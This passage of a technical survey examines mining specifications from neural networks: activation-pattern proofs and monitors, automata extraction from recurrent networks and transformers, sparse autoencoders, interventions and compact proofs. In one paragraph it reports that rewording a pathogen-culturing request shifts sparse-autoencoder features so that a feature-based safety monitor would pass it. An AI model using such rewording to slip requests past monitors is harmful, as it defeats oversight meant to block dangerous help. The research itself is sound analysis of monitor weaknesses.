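| 0.90 | 8% | 0 |

For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels every input that matches the pattern as a 1, however different from the training images. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 percent. This guarantee is much broader than Prophecy's, which holds only within the observed ranges.

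The stricter standard of evidence gave a worse specification. With δ = 1.00, the pattern for the digit 1 covers 99 percent of the test images, but it is so loose that Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels, even for small changes to a single image. For any two digits, the researchers could also construct inputs that matched both δ = 1.00 patterns. With δ = 0.99, they proved that no such inputs exist. Daikon would have rejected the additional conditions in the 0.99 patterns, because each fails on some training images.

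Geng and colleagues suggest that the proved pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But the pattern describes the network's own neurons, and the proof shows only that the network labels every matching image a 1. An image could match the pattern even if no person would read it as a 1.

Photographs are harder than digits, and no δ = 1.00 patterns exist for CIFAR10, a collection of small color pictures. The researchers took seven pictures for which the competition's usual robustness claim was false and also required the changed picture to match the pattern. With δ = 0.90, they verified three of the seven for changes ten times the usual size, though they checked each picture against only one wrong label.

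### Warnings from unfamiliar patterns

Recorded activations can also be useful without a proof. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store the on-off patterns that a layer near the output produces for correctly classified training images. When the network is in use, a monitor gives a warning if a new pattern differs in more than γ neurons from every pattern stored for the predicted class.

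Their MNIST network misclassified 1.19 percent of the validation images. The last column here follows from the other figures:

| γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were real errors | Errors that got a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

A strict monitor catches most errors, but nine out of ten of its warnings are false alarms. A lenient monitor's warnings are right more often, but it misses five out of six errors. Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning always means the network did not produce a similar pattern for that class in training. The network may still classify such an input correctly.

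Other monitors resemble Daikon even more closely. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes monitors that store the smallest and largest activation of each neuron over the training data.

### Working backward from the output

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, which also tries to tell whether a prediction is trustworthy. Instead of mining conditions from runs, DeepInfer starts with a condition on the output, such as a score of at least 0.95, and works backward through the weights to a condition on each input feature, such as a patient's age. It then counts how often the validation data violate these conditions. For new data, it compares the number of violations with the average and reports "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain".

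Unlike preconditions derived backward from ordinary code, DeepInfer's preconditions don't guarantee the postcondition, because a layer's calculation usually has no exact inverse and the tool uses a least-squares approximation. Suppose a network computes y = x1 − x2, and y must be at least 1. The least-squares solution is x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5. DeepInfer's published rules keep the direction of the inequality, so they would seem to give x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ −0.5. The input (1, 3) meets both conditions, yet y is −2. The conditions can therefore guide a heuristic, but a verifier couldn't rely on them as a specification.

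Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks that use tabular data about patients, houses and bank customers. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84. SelfChecker, an earlier tool that compares a new input's activations with those from training, had a recall of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.52.

These figures need a baseline for comparison, because they appear to measure how well the tool recognizes correct predictions, which are the majority. One of the example networks is right 77 percent of the time. A tool that labeled all of that network's predictions as correct, without any analysis, would have a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.87.

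*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compares Prophecy with both tools. Only Prophecy could handle both images and tables without modification, and SelfChecker seemed to need the most computing resources. Two of Prophecy's developers worked on the study.

### A vision-language model

The networks described so far are tiny by current standards. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP classified 5,173 pictures as "car" or "truck" with 98.12 percent accuracy. They then used 400 pictures it had classified correctly and 97 it had misclassified to look for rules that predict whether its answer is right.

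They recorded 263,168 activations per picture from one of the model's inner layers. Collecting these took 262 seconds and finding the rules took another 81, so the size of the model was not an obstacle. These were the main rules:

| What the rule predicts | Conditions | Training pictures that support it | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 6 | 277 | 66.99% | 69.00% |
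| A wrong answer | 3 | 21 | 36.36% | 8.16% |

The test results don't support the researchers' claim that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behavior. The percentages imply a test set of 149 pictures, of which CLIP had classified 100 correctly. A picture picked at random would therefore have a 67 percent chance of being one that CLIP got right, which is the same as the first rule's precision. The second rule was right for 4 of the 11 pictures it applied to, or 36 percent, but CLIP had misclassified 33 percent of all the test pictures.

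In another version, the researchers looked for separate rules for cars and trucks. The rule for correctly classified cars had a precision of 59 percent. But the figures imply that CLIP correctly classified 50 of the 71 cars in the test set, so a rule that predicted a correct classification for every car would have a precision of 70 percent.

Both main rules had been perfect on the training pictures. But with 263,168 neurons to choose from and fewer than 400 pictures, a decision tree can easily find a few that happen to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If each of the six conditions can use any neuron, either direction of inequality and any 32-bit number as its limit, there are about 10⁹² possible rules. Even if the 277 supporting pictures were independent random draws, one could conclude from the earlier formula for random runs, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rule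 fails on at most about 54 percent of the pictures that meet its conditions.

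## Can automata be extracted from recurrent networks and transformers?

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, much as a finite automaton does, rather than all at once like the networks in the previous section. Researchers have therefore tried to describe trained recurrent networks with automata, using some of the same methods that recover state machines from programs.

### Hidden states

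A recurrent network stores a list of numbers called its hidden state. At each step t, it computes a new hidden state h from the previous one and the next symbol x:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t)

An automaton computes its next state q in the same way:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, x_t)

An automaton's state q has only finitely many possible values, while a recurrent network's hidden state h can be any point in a space with one dimension for each hidden neuron. After the last symbol, the network uses h to accept or reject the sequence.

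Suppose a network has learned to accept any sequence of 0s and 1s that doesn't contain three 0s in a row. An automaton needs four states to do the same. Three record whether the sequence so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two, and the fourth is for sequences that have already broken the rule. If the network works in a similar way, its hidden states should form groups that correspond to these four.

### Dividing the hidden states into boxes

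In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) saw such groups in a four-neuron network trained on this language. To turn groups into an automaton, they divide each neuron's range into q equal intervals, giving q^N boxes for N neurons. They start from the network's initial hidden state, try each symbol and note which box the new hidden state falls into. Each new box becomes a state of the automaton, and they repeat the process from there until they find no new boxes. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states. In an example with two neurons and nine boxes, the search reached six boxes, and the resulting automaton accepted exactly the sequences without three 0s in a row.

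The choice of q affects the result. Omlin and Giles used a random ten-state automaton to generate training sequences, trained networks with eight neurons on them, and extracted automata with every q from 2 to 10. Often, several different automata classified all the training sequences correctly. The researchers recommend the one with the smallest q, which was also the smallest automaton. These are the average error rates on random sequences of 1,000 symbols:

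| Training sequences | Network | Recommended automaton | Other automata that fit the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With enough training data, the recommended automaton was much more accurate than the network it came from. This helps someone who wants to learn the language, but it means the automaton doesn't describe the network accurately. The networks trained on 1,000 sequences misclassified about one long sequence in 22, and the automata predicted almost none of these mistakes.

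### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argues that extraction methods of this kind can produce automata that the network doesn't implement. Two hidden states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. The boxes group hidden states by closeness, which doesn't guarantee equivalence.

One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps only the fractional part. It outputs A, B or C depending on which third of the range the number is in. Starting from 0.100 and from 0.101 gives the same outputs for seven steps. At the eighth step, the numbers are 0.600 and 0.856, so the outputs are B and C. Halving the size of the boxes delays such a disagreement by only about one step. Kolen also built a three-neuron recurrent network that behaves similarly. He started it from 1,000 hidden states within 0.01 of a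 single point, and after 50 steps they had spread through the network's whole range.

He also argues that the observer's choice of regions can change what kind of machine the system appears to be. For example, an observer could watch a white dot on a spinning wheel and record at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left. This produces sequences such as `rrrlll`, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. No finite automaton can recognize the full set of sequences from wheels of all speeds, because it would have to count the r's. An automaton with a stack (a memory that returns the most recent item first) can. But if the observer divides the view of the same wheels into three regions, the sequences look like `rrrccclll`, and a stack is no longer enough.

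Neither the wheel nor the three-neuron network was trained, so these examples show only what can go wrong. But in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe trained recurrent networks that learn to predict languages no finite automaton can process. Kolen concedes that his objection may not matter if the goal is to obtain a useful automaton and throw the network away.

### The network as a teacher for L*

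*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids relying on the boxes by using the L* algorithm with the network as the teacher. The network answers a membership query by classifying a sequence. It is in some ways easier to query than a TLS server, because it is easy to reset and always gives the same answer to the same query.

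To answer equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues also use the network's hidden states. They build a second automaton from regions of the hidden-state space, much as Omlin and Giles did, but they start with a single region and split it only when necessary. When this automaton conflicts with the one L* proposed, they run the network to see which is wrong.

Suppose L* has proposed the four-state automaton for sequences without three 0s in a row, and that the sequences 0 and 00 lead to hidden states in the same region. In the proposed automaton they lead to different states, because one more 0 is allowed after 0 but not after 00. The tool therefore runs the network on 00 and 000:

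- If the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, the region is too coarse, and the tool splits it.
- If the network accepts 000, the proposed automaton is wrong, and L* receives 000 as a counterexample.

The regions therefore affect only where the tool searches for errors in the proposed automaton. Every counterexample is a sequence for which the network and the proposed automaton give different outputs, and every state in the final automaton comes from the network's outputs on actual inputs. A poor division of the space therefore cannot add states that the network's behavior doesn't require.

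But the search can stop too early, because the two automata can agree even when both misrepresent the network. In one experiment, the tool accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language.

The researchers tested networks with between 50 and 500 neurons per layer, all of which had classified their training sequences perfectly:

| Language | Symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
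| Seven standard test languages, known as the Tomita grammars | 2 | The correct automaton for each, in under 2 seconds |
| 54 random languages that need 5 or 10 states | 3 or 5 | The exact target language for 36 networks within 30 seconds |
| Balanced parentheses with letters in between | 28 | Automata that are correct up to eight levels of nesting |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 31 | An automaton with 118 states, still unfinished after 400 seconds |
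| Simple email addresses | 38 | No usable automaton after 400 seconds |

The older method was impractical for networks of this size. Even with two intervals per neuron, the smallest networks had 2⁵⁰ boxes. The search didn't finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata it produced often had more than 60,000 states.

No finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses at every depth. L* produced a series of automata, and most counterexamples raised the depth the automaton could handle by one. When the researchers replaced their counterexample search with random tests, L* reached a depth of only two or three, because random sequences rarely contain deeply nested parentheses.

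### Errors behind perfect test scores

The email network had classified all 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences correctly. The tool took 1.6 seconds to find that the network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. The network also accepted `2hs.net` and `5x.nem`. Random testing found no such errors in 400 seconds.

By the earlier formula for random runs, a perfect score on 2,000 sequences implies an error rate of at most about 0.15 percent, with 95 percent confidence, but only for sequences from the same source. The researchers made their invalid addresses by altering valid ones, and sequences like `25.net` may have been rare among them.

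The network for the digits 1 to 5 is more worrying. It too had perfect training and test scores, and after 9.5 seconds L* proposed exactly the automaton for the intended language. If the search had stopped there, the result would have looked like proof that the network had learned the rule. After another 85 seconds, the tool found that the network accepted `aca11`, which contains only the digit 1. The unfinished automaton with 118 states also agreed with the network on every training sequence, so there was no way to tell from the training data which automaton described the network better.

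Weiss and colleagues report often finding simple mistakes in networks with perfect scores. L* can't tolerate noise, so it treats each irregularity as part of the language and adds states to account for it. For a badly trained network, the automaton quickly becomes too large to finish or read. The counterexamples are still useful, because each is a real input that someone can compare with the intended rule.

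### From hidden states to code

An automaton with numbered states doesn't explain what the states mean. MIPS, a method that Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced, tries to turn a recurrent network into a short Python program with meaningful variables. It has four steps:

1. **Train.** MIPS looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task with 100 percent accuracy.
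2. **Simplify.** It transforms the weights into a simpler form that leaves the network's behavior essentially unchanged.
3. **Find the states.** It groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to interpret each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. **Find the formulas.** It lists how these values change at each step and searches for the shortest formulas that produce the same changes.

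For example, in a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. MIPS mapped these to two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program adds the digits one pair at a time and carries, as people do on paper. The researchers then used a verifier to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones not in the tests.

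Whole numbers appear as evenly spaced points in a network's hidden states. For example, if the hidden states of a one-neuron network are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The states equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and MIPS uses these whole numbers as the values of a variable.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. These examples show how narrow the difference between success and failure can be:

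| Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|
| Adding binary numbers | Adding numbers in bases 3 to 7 |
| A running total modulo 3 | A running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| The sum of the last two to seven numbers | The largest or smallest number so far |
| Whether the last two numbers are equal | Whether the parentheses so far are balanced |

The researchers had already excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures occurred during extraction. Noise in some networks put a few wrong entries in the list of changes, so no simple formula fit it. Other networks stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate values, for example to track which number had occurred most often. The networks were also tiny; sixteen tasks needed only one hidden neuron, and the largest network had 81.

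Without the simplification step, MIPS produced a program for summing the last five numbers that was full of constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs describe the same calculation, so the readable variables depend partly on how MIPS rewrote the network.

### Shortcuts in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process all the symbols of an input in parallel through a fixed number of layers, rather than updating a single hidden state after each symbol. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions. A 12-layer transformer therefore can't take 100 steps in a row to read 100 symbols, but it may still give the same answers as an automaton that does.

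Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a transformer's solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. For example, an automaton can tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s by switching between two states at every 1. A transformer can instead use attention to count all the 1s at once and then determine whether the count is odd, which takes only one layer.

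A more general shortcut works for every finite automaton. Each symbol defines a rule that maps each current state to the next. A layer can combine the rules for two neighboring symbols into one rule for the pair, and the next layer can combine pairs into groups of four. A sequence of 100 symbols takes seven layers instead of 100 steps. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a large class of automata, the number of layers need not grow with the length of the sequence.

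They then trained transformers with up to 16 layers to reproduce the states of 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate. But the transformers' accuracy fell when the sequences were longer than those in training or contained an unusual share of 1s, while a recurrent network's accuracy did not.

Counting would explain these failures on the odd-or-even task. A million random sequences of 100 bits would probably include none with more than 75 ones, so a transformer that counted the ones would never learn whether a count such as 80 is odd or even. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy did fall for rare counts, but they looked inside only a few of the networks and don't claim to know exactly how most of them work.

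The two-state automaton describes this transformer's behavior very well on ordinary sequences. But anyone who took it as a description of the mechanism would look for a bit that switches at every 1, and would not expect mistakes on sequences with many 1s. By contrast, transformers that the researchers trained to write out intermediate results and to favor recent positions learned step-by-step solutions that also worked on longer sequences.

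### A test that looks further than the next token

A language model predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or other symbol) in a sequence. If the sequences come from a known automaton, such as the rules of a game, one can test the model by checking how often it predicts a legal continuation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that this test can be badly misleading.

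Their example is a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has space. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random, without keeping any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. A model can therefore predict next tokens almost perfectly without coming close to learning the rules, even though perfect predictions would mean that it had learned them exactly.

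The next-token test has the same weakness as k-tails with k = 1, which treated all attempts before the lockout as the same state. Suppose one board is empty and another has ten disks in the first column. Both allow the same moves until each gets 990 more disks in that column, when the second board has no room there for another.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations in two ways:

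- **Compression.** If two sequences lead to the same state of the true automaton, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that are legal after one and not the other, and only in the right case.

The researchers applied this approach to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true automaton is the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turn was valid nearly 100 percent of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two points, but they did badly on the longer tests. When the researchers reconstructed a map from each model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when they were forced to take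 detours. In the board game Othello and in logic puzzles, the researchers similarly found that models could score well despite having learned incoherent rules.

These tests require the true automaton, so they can check whether a model has learned a known specification but can't discover an unknown one.

### Larger alphabets and the choice of symbols

The networks in the L* experiments read at most 38 symbols, while a language model's vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens. By the bound for the economical version of L*, learning a ten-state automaton takes at most 3,900 membership queries with 38 symbols, but up to about five million with 50,000.

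*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that needs only recorded traces and works with very large or infinite alphabets, such as lists of decimal numbers. But its evaluation begins with networks trained on the Tomita grammars, which have two symbols. For transformers, *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that approximates the model with a continuous-state automaton, then converts that automaton into a finite one.

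Another option is to group many inputs under a few names, as the mapper did for TLS. For example, one could classify each message to a chatbot as a request, a refusal or a change of topic. The automaton would describe the chatbot only in these terms, and two messages with the same name could lead to different behavior. A language model also gives almost every token some probability, so someone has to set a threshold below which a continuation counts as rejected, as Vafa and colleagues did. A different threshold can produce a different automaton from the same model, much as different regions changed the apparent language of Kolen's wheels.

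Even with the symbols and threshold fixed, an automaton that matches every answer specifies only the model's input–output behavior. The two-state automaton for odd and even counts fits both a recurrent network that flips a bit and a transformer that counts. Telling them apart requires examining their activations, as MIPS does when it matches clusters of hidden states to bits. But finding the right information in the activations doesn't show that the model behaves correctly. The taxi models' activations appeared to encode the current location, even though the routes the models allowed didn't fit any possible map of Manhattan.

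## What would it take to specify a component inside a network?

A verifier can check a large program one procedure at a time because each procedure has a contract. Doing the same for a network would require specifications of individual components, such as neurons, attention heads or groups of neurons that work together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, already describe components informally. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this work to figuring out what a program does from its machine code, where the network's weights correspond to the code and its activations to the contents of memory.

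The comparison extends to specification mining:

| Program | Network |
|---|---|
| Program point | A location in the network, such as the output of one layer |
| Variable | A neuron, or a feature spread over many neurons |
| Execution trace | Recorded activations |
| Test suite | The collection of inputs, or corpus |
| Template | An assumed form of rule, such as "if A is active, B is active" |
| Verifier | A tool that proves bounds on the network's values |

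The comparison in the top row is loose. A programmer decides where a procedure begins and ends, but researchers choose the boundaries of a network component themselves, and may treat single neurons as components in one study and large groups of neurons in another.

### A four-neuron example

Suppose a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. This operation is known as XOR. The network has four neurons:

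a = ReLU(x1 + x2)

b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

c = ReLU(x1 − x2)

d = ReLU(x2 − x1)

It computes (a − 2b + c + d)/2 and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.25.

| x1 | x2 | a | b | c | d | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

If the corpus leaves out the bottom row, a tool like Daikon could report that b is always 0 and that a = c + d. Both would be false positives, so an input corpus has the same weakness as a test suite.

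### What is easier than in a program

In other ways a network is a better subject than a program. Recording all of its activations is simple because they are lists of numbers, with no pointers to follow or objects to translate. The activations from a large corpus can still fill a disk, as Netty's traces did, but researchers don't have to keep them. They can rerun the network on the same input and get essentially the same numbers.

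Inputs are also easy to produce. Any text is a valid input to a language model, while de Ruiter and Poll had to write most of a TLS implementation before they could send their servers unusual messages.

The greatest advantage is that researchers can stop the network at any layer, set one neuron to a chosen value, leave all the others alone and let the run continue. Changing a variable in a running program, by contrast, may crash it or corrupt a file.

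Olah adds a more general reason for optimism. Nobody can examine a network's behavior on every possible input, but its weights are a complete and finite description of that behavior. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people can often understand them eventually.

### Finding the variables

Daikon gets its variables and their names from the source code. Someone who has only a program's machine code must first work out which parts of memory belong together and what each part stores. Olah argues that researchers face almost the same task with a network's activations, and that everything else depends on it.

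Sometimes each neuron has a clear meaning. Olah attributes this to functions such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately and so make it useful for the network to store one thing per neuron, much as processors that work on bytes make it useful to store one thing per byte. But networks often pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

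One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive". Suppose two neurons store three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along its arrow gives 1 and measuring along the other two gives −0.5. Setting negative values to zero then recovers the features exactly. But if two features are active, both with strength 1, each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are active at once.

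A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the features. From a layer's activations h, it computes a much longer list of features f, and from these it tries to rebuild h:

f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

h ≈ W₂f + b₂

Here φ is a function such as ReLU, and training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Training also penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, so only a few are active for any input. A language model then usually labels each feature by summarizing the inputs that activate it. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing the activations it receives.

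Errors in the features carry over to any rule about them. In the example with three arrows, the rule "feature 1 is above 0.8 whenever the text is in French" would fail whenever another feature was active too, even if the network represented French perfectly. Errors in the reconstruction also add up. If each of 768 activations may be off by as much as 1, a weighted sum with weights of average size 0.05 may be off by as much as 38. The errors usually cancel partly, but we can't assume this in a proof.

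Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how stable the features are by replacing one word of a sentence with a dictionary synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. Across nine combinations of language model and tool, the overlap in the most affected layer corresponds to roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 features staying the same. The autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was the least stable. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, only about two of its 20 features remained.

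In their main example, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activates features about pathogens. After a small change in wording, it most strongly activates features about workplace culture, so a safety monitor that relied on the most active features would let the request through.

Some of the features may have changed because the network's computation changed, rather than because of the autoencoder. GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed for 21 percent of the one-word replacements. But Ladner and Althoff also cite findings that autoencoders trained twice on the same network and data learn different features, and that labels for features from networks with random weights score about as well as labels for features from trained networks. Good labels are therefore weak evidence that the features are the network's real variables.

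*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for going back to ordinary neurons. This would avoid the reconstruction errors, though each neuron might still mix several concepts.

### Rules with tolerances

Daikon's practice of dropping a candidate after one contradiction is too strict for most activations, because two quantities that play the same role may be 3.02 and 2.97. One exception is a value of exactly 0, which ReLU produces often, so "this feature is off" needs no tolerance. Most other equalities need the form

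|y − (x₁ + x₂)| ≤ δ

The choice of δ matters. If it is too small, the tool rejects useful rules, and if it is too large, nearly everything passes.

At the last layer, a researcher can base the tolerance on the network's decision. Suppose a language model chooses between two tokens, and its score for each is a weighted sum of the final activations. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses the fact that an error of up to ε in every activation can reduce the leading token's advantage by at most

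ε · Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the two tokens' weights for activation i. If the lead is 3 and the sum is 150, any error below 0.02 leaves the choice unchanged. In earlier layers there is no such simple formula, because later layers can amplify an error.

A tool would also have many candidate rules to test. An autoencoder with 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs of features and 680 billion triples. Daikon has handled millions of candidates for a short program, so testing all the pairs seems feasible. To test rules of the form "if A is active, B is active", a tool can count how often each feature is active and how often each pair is active together. Few features are active at once, so each input requires relatively few updates. If 100 features are active, for example, the tool updates only 4,950 of the pair counts. At four bytes per count, storing the counts would take about half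 a gigabyte for all pairs and 2.7 terabytes for all triples.

The harder problem is getting enough evidence. By the earlier formula for random runs, the number of candidate rules has little effect on how many runs are needed, but a run counts only if the rule's condition applies. To be 95 percent confident that every surviving rule of the form "if A is active, B is active" fails at most 1 percent of the time, a tool needs about 2,200 inputs that activate A. If A is active for one input in 10,000, that takes about 22 million inputs. For a rule of the form "if A and B are active, C is active", two unrelated features this rare would be active together in only one in 100 million inputs, and the tool would need about 310 billion inputs. Researchers can search for inputs that activate the right features, but those inputs are not a random sample of normal use.

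### Changing an activation

A rule can hold for every possible input without describing how the network works, because two features may be active together only because the text usually contains both concepts. An intervention can show whether one feature influences the other. In the four-neuron network, the rule a = c + d holds in the top three rows, but setting c to 5 leaves a unchanged. The rule holds in those rows only because the neurons receive the same inputs.

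Interventions can also test whether a component has a proposed role. Suppose someone claims that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and then uses b to rule out the case where both are. We can test this by running the network on (0, 1) with b replaced by 1, its value for (1, 1). If the claim is right, the network should now output "no", as it would if both inputs were 1. The result is (1 − 2 + 0 + 1)/2 = 0, which means "no", as predicted. Researchers call this an interchange intervention and report the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction.

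Deleting a component, by setting it to 0, is simpler but can mislead:

| Deleted | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| b | Wrong for (1, 1) |
| a, c or d alone | None |
| a and b together | None |
| a, c and d together | Always "no" |

Deleting a has no effect because c and d can perform the task by themselves. Deleting b does harm only because b cancels part of a, so the network works without b once a is gone. Someone who looked only at the top two rows might wrongly conclude that only b matters, but b can't perform the task alone. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a similar example, in which removing either of two components breaks a network but removing both does not.

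Real networks can also work around a change. Somani replaced part of a small transformer with a human-readable program, then trained the rest to restore its performance. The transformer could do the task again, but it no longer relied on the program. After Somani changed the training to make the program matter, the calculation moved through a different attention head.

An intervention may also create a situation that never occurs in normal use. For example, replacing b with its average over the four inputs would set it to 0.25, a value it never has in an actual run. Some researchers have warned that interventions can activate "dormant pathways", routes through the network that it doesn't normally use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the response that an explanation can still be useful if it lets people predict and control the network.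 That may be enough for changing the network's behavior, but not for learning what a component does in ordinary runs.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) objects that interchange tests compare outputs without directly checking that the internal values match the explanation, so passing every test doesn't establish that they match. It proposes checking each component separately as well as the whole, because small errors in the components can compound.

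### Many explanations for one network

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to produce some behavior. The four-neuron network contains two separate circuits for the same task. Neurons a and b alone give the right answers by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both. Neurons c and d alone give the same answers by checking whether only the first input is 1 or only the second, so the answers don't favor either explanation.

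One could object that this network was built to make the point. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in networks that had learned XOR by training. They used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to list every circuit, and looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran each circuit alone and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.
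- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two ways to compute XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could store the intermediate results, using interchange interventions as the test. They found 159 assignments with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

There are many interpretations partly because a neuron's activation has to be divided into "true" and "false". Neuron a takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. With a cutoff between 0 and 1, it means "at least one input is 1", and with a cutoff between 1 and 2, it means "both inputs are 1". The other neurons may rule out one of these meanings, but in the trained networks they often didn't.

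Larger networks had more explanations. As the size of each hidden layer rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because less of the network was left for duplicates, but using more than four operations did not clearly reduce it further.

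These networks are tiny, and nobody has shown that language models have the problem to the same degree. The researchers also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each could form a complete circuit with any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

All these explanations agree about the network's answers. A specification of XOR as a whole has four rows, and anyone can check it. A neuron inside the network is harder to specify, because "this neuron means at least one" and "this neuron means both" can each pass all the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation could not single one out.

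### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs to test an explanation. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92 percent of sequences.

The first of them to be analyzed does the task by attending more to larger numbers, with each step up in size multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copying the number that gets the most attention. Measurements on the other 150 gave similar results.

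One can calculate the exact accuracy without any explanation by running all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. But this is impossible for larger inputs, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs that the accuracy is at least some value. These are some of their results, averaged over the 151 transformers:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
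| Run only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2 million | 34.9% |

Three facts about the transformers made the proofs shorter:

1. **Attention takes a weighted average.** If a transformer is right for certain simple sequences, it must also be right for mixtures of them. The simple sequences contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other.
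2. **Order hardly matters.** The proof can assume the worst possible order instead of checking each one, and little accuracy is lost.
3. **Attention depends mainly on a number's size.** The proof can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst member of the group.

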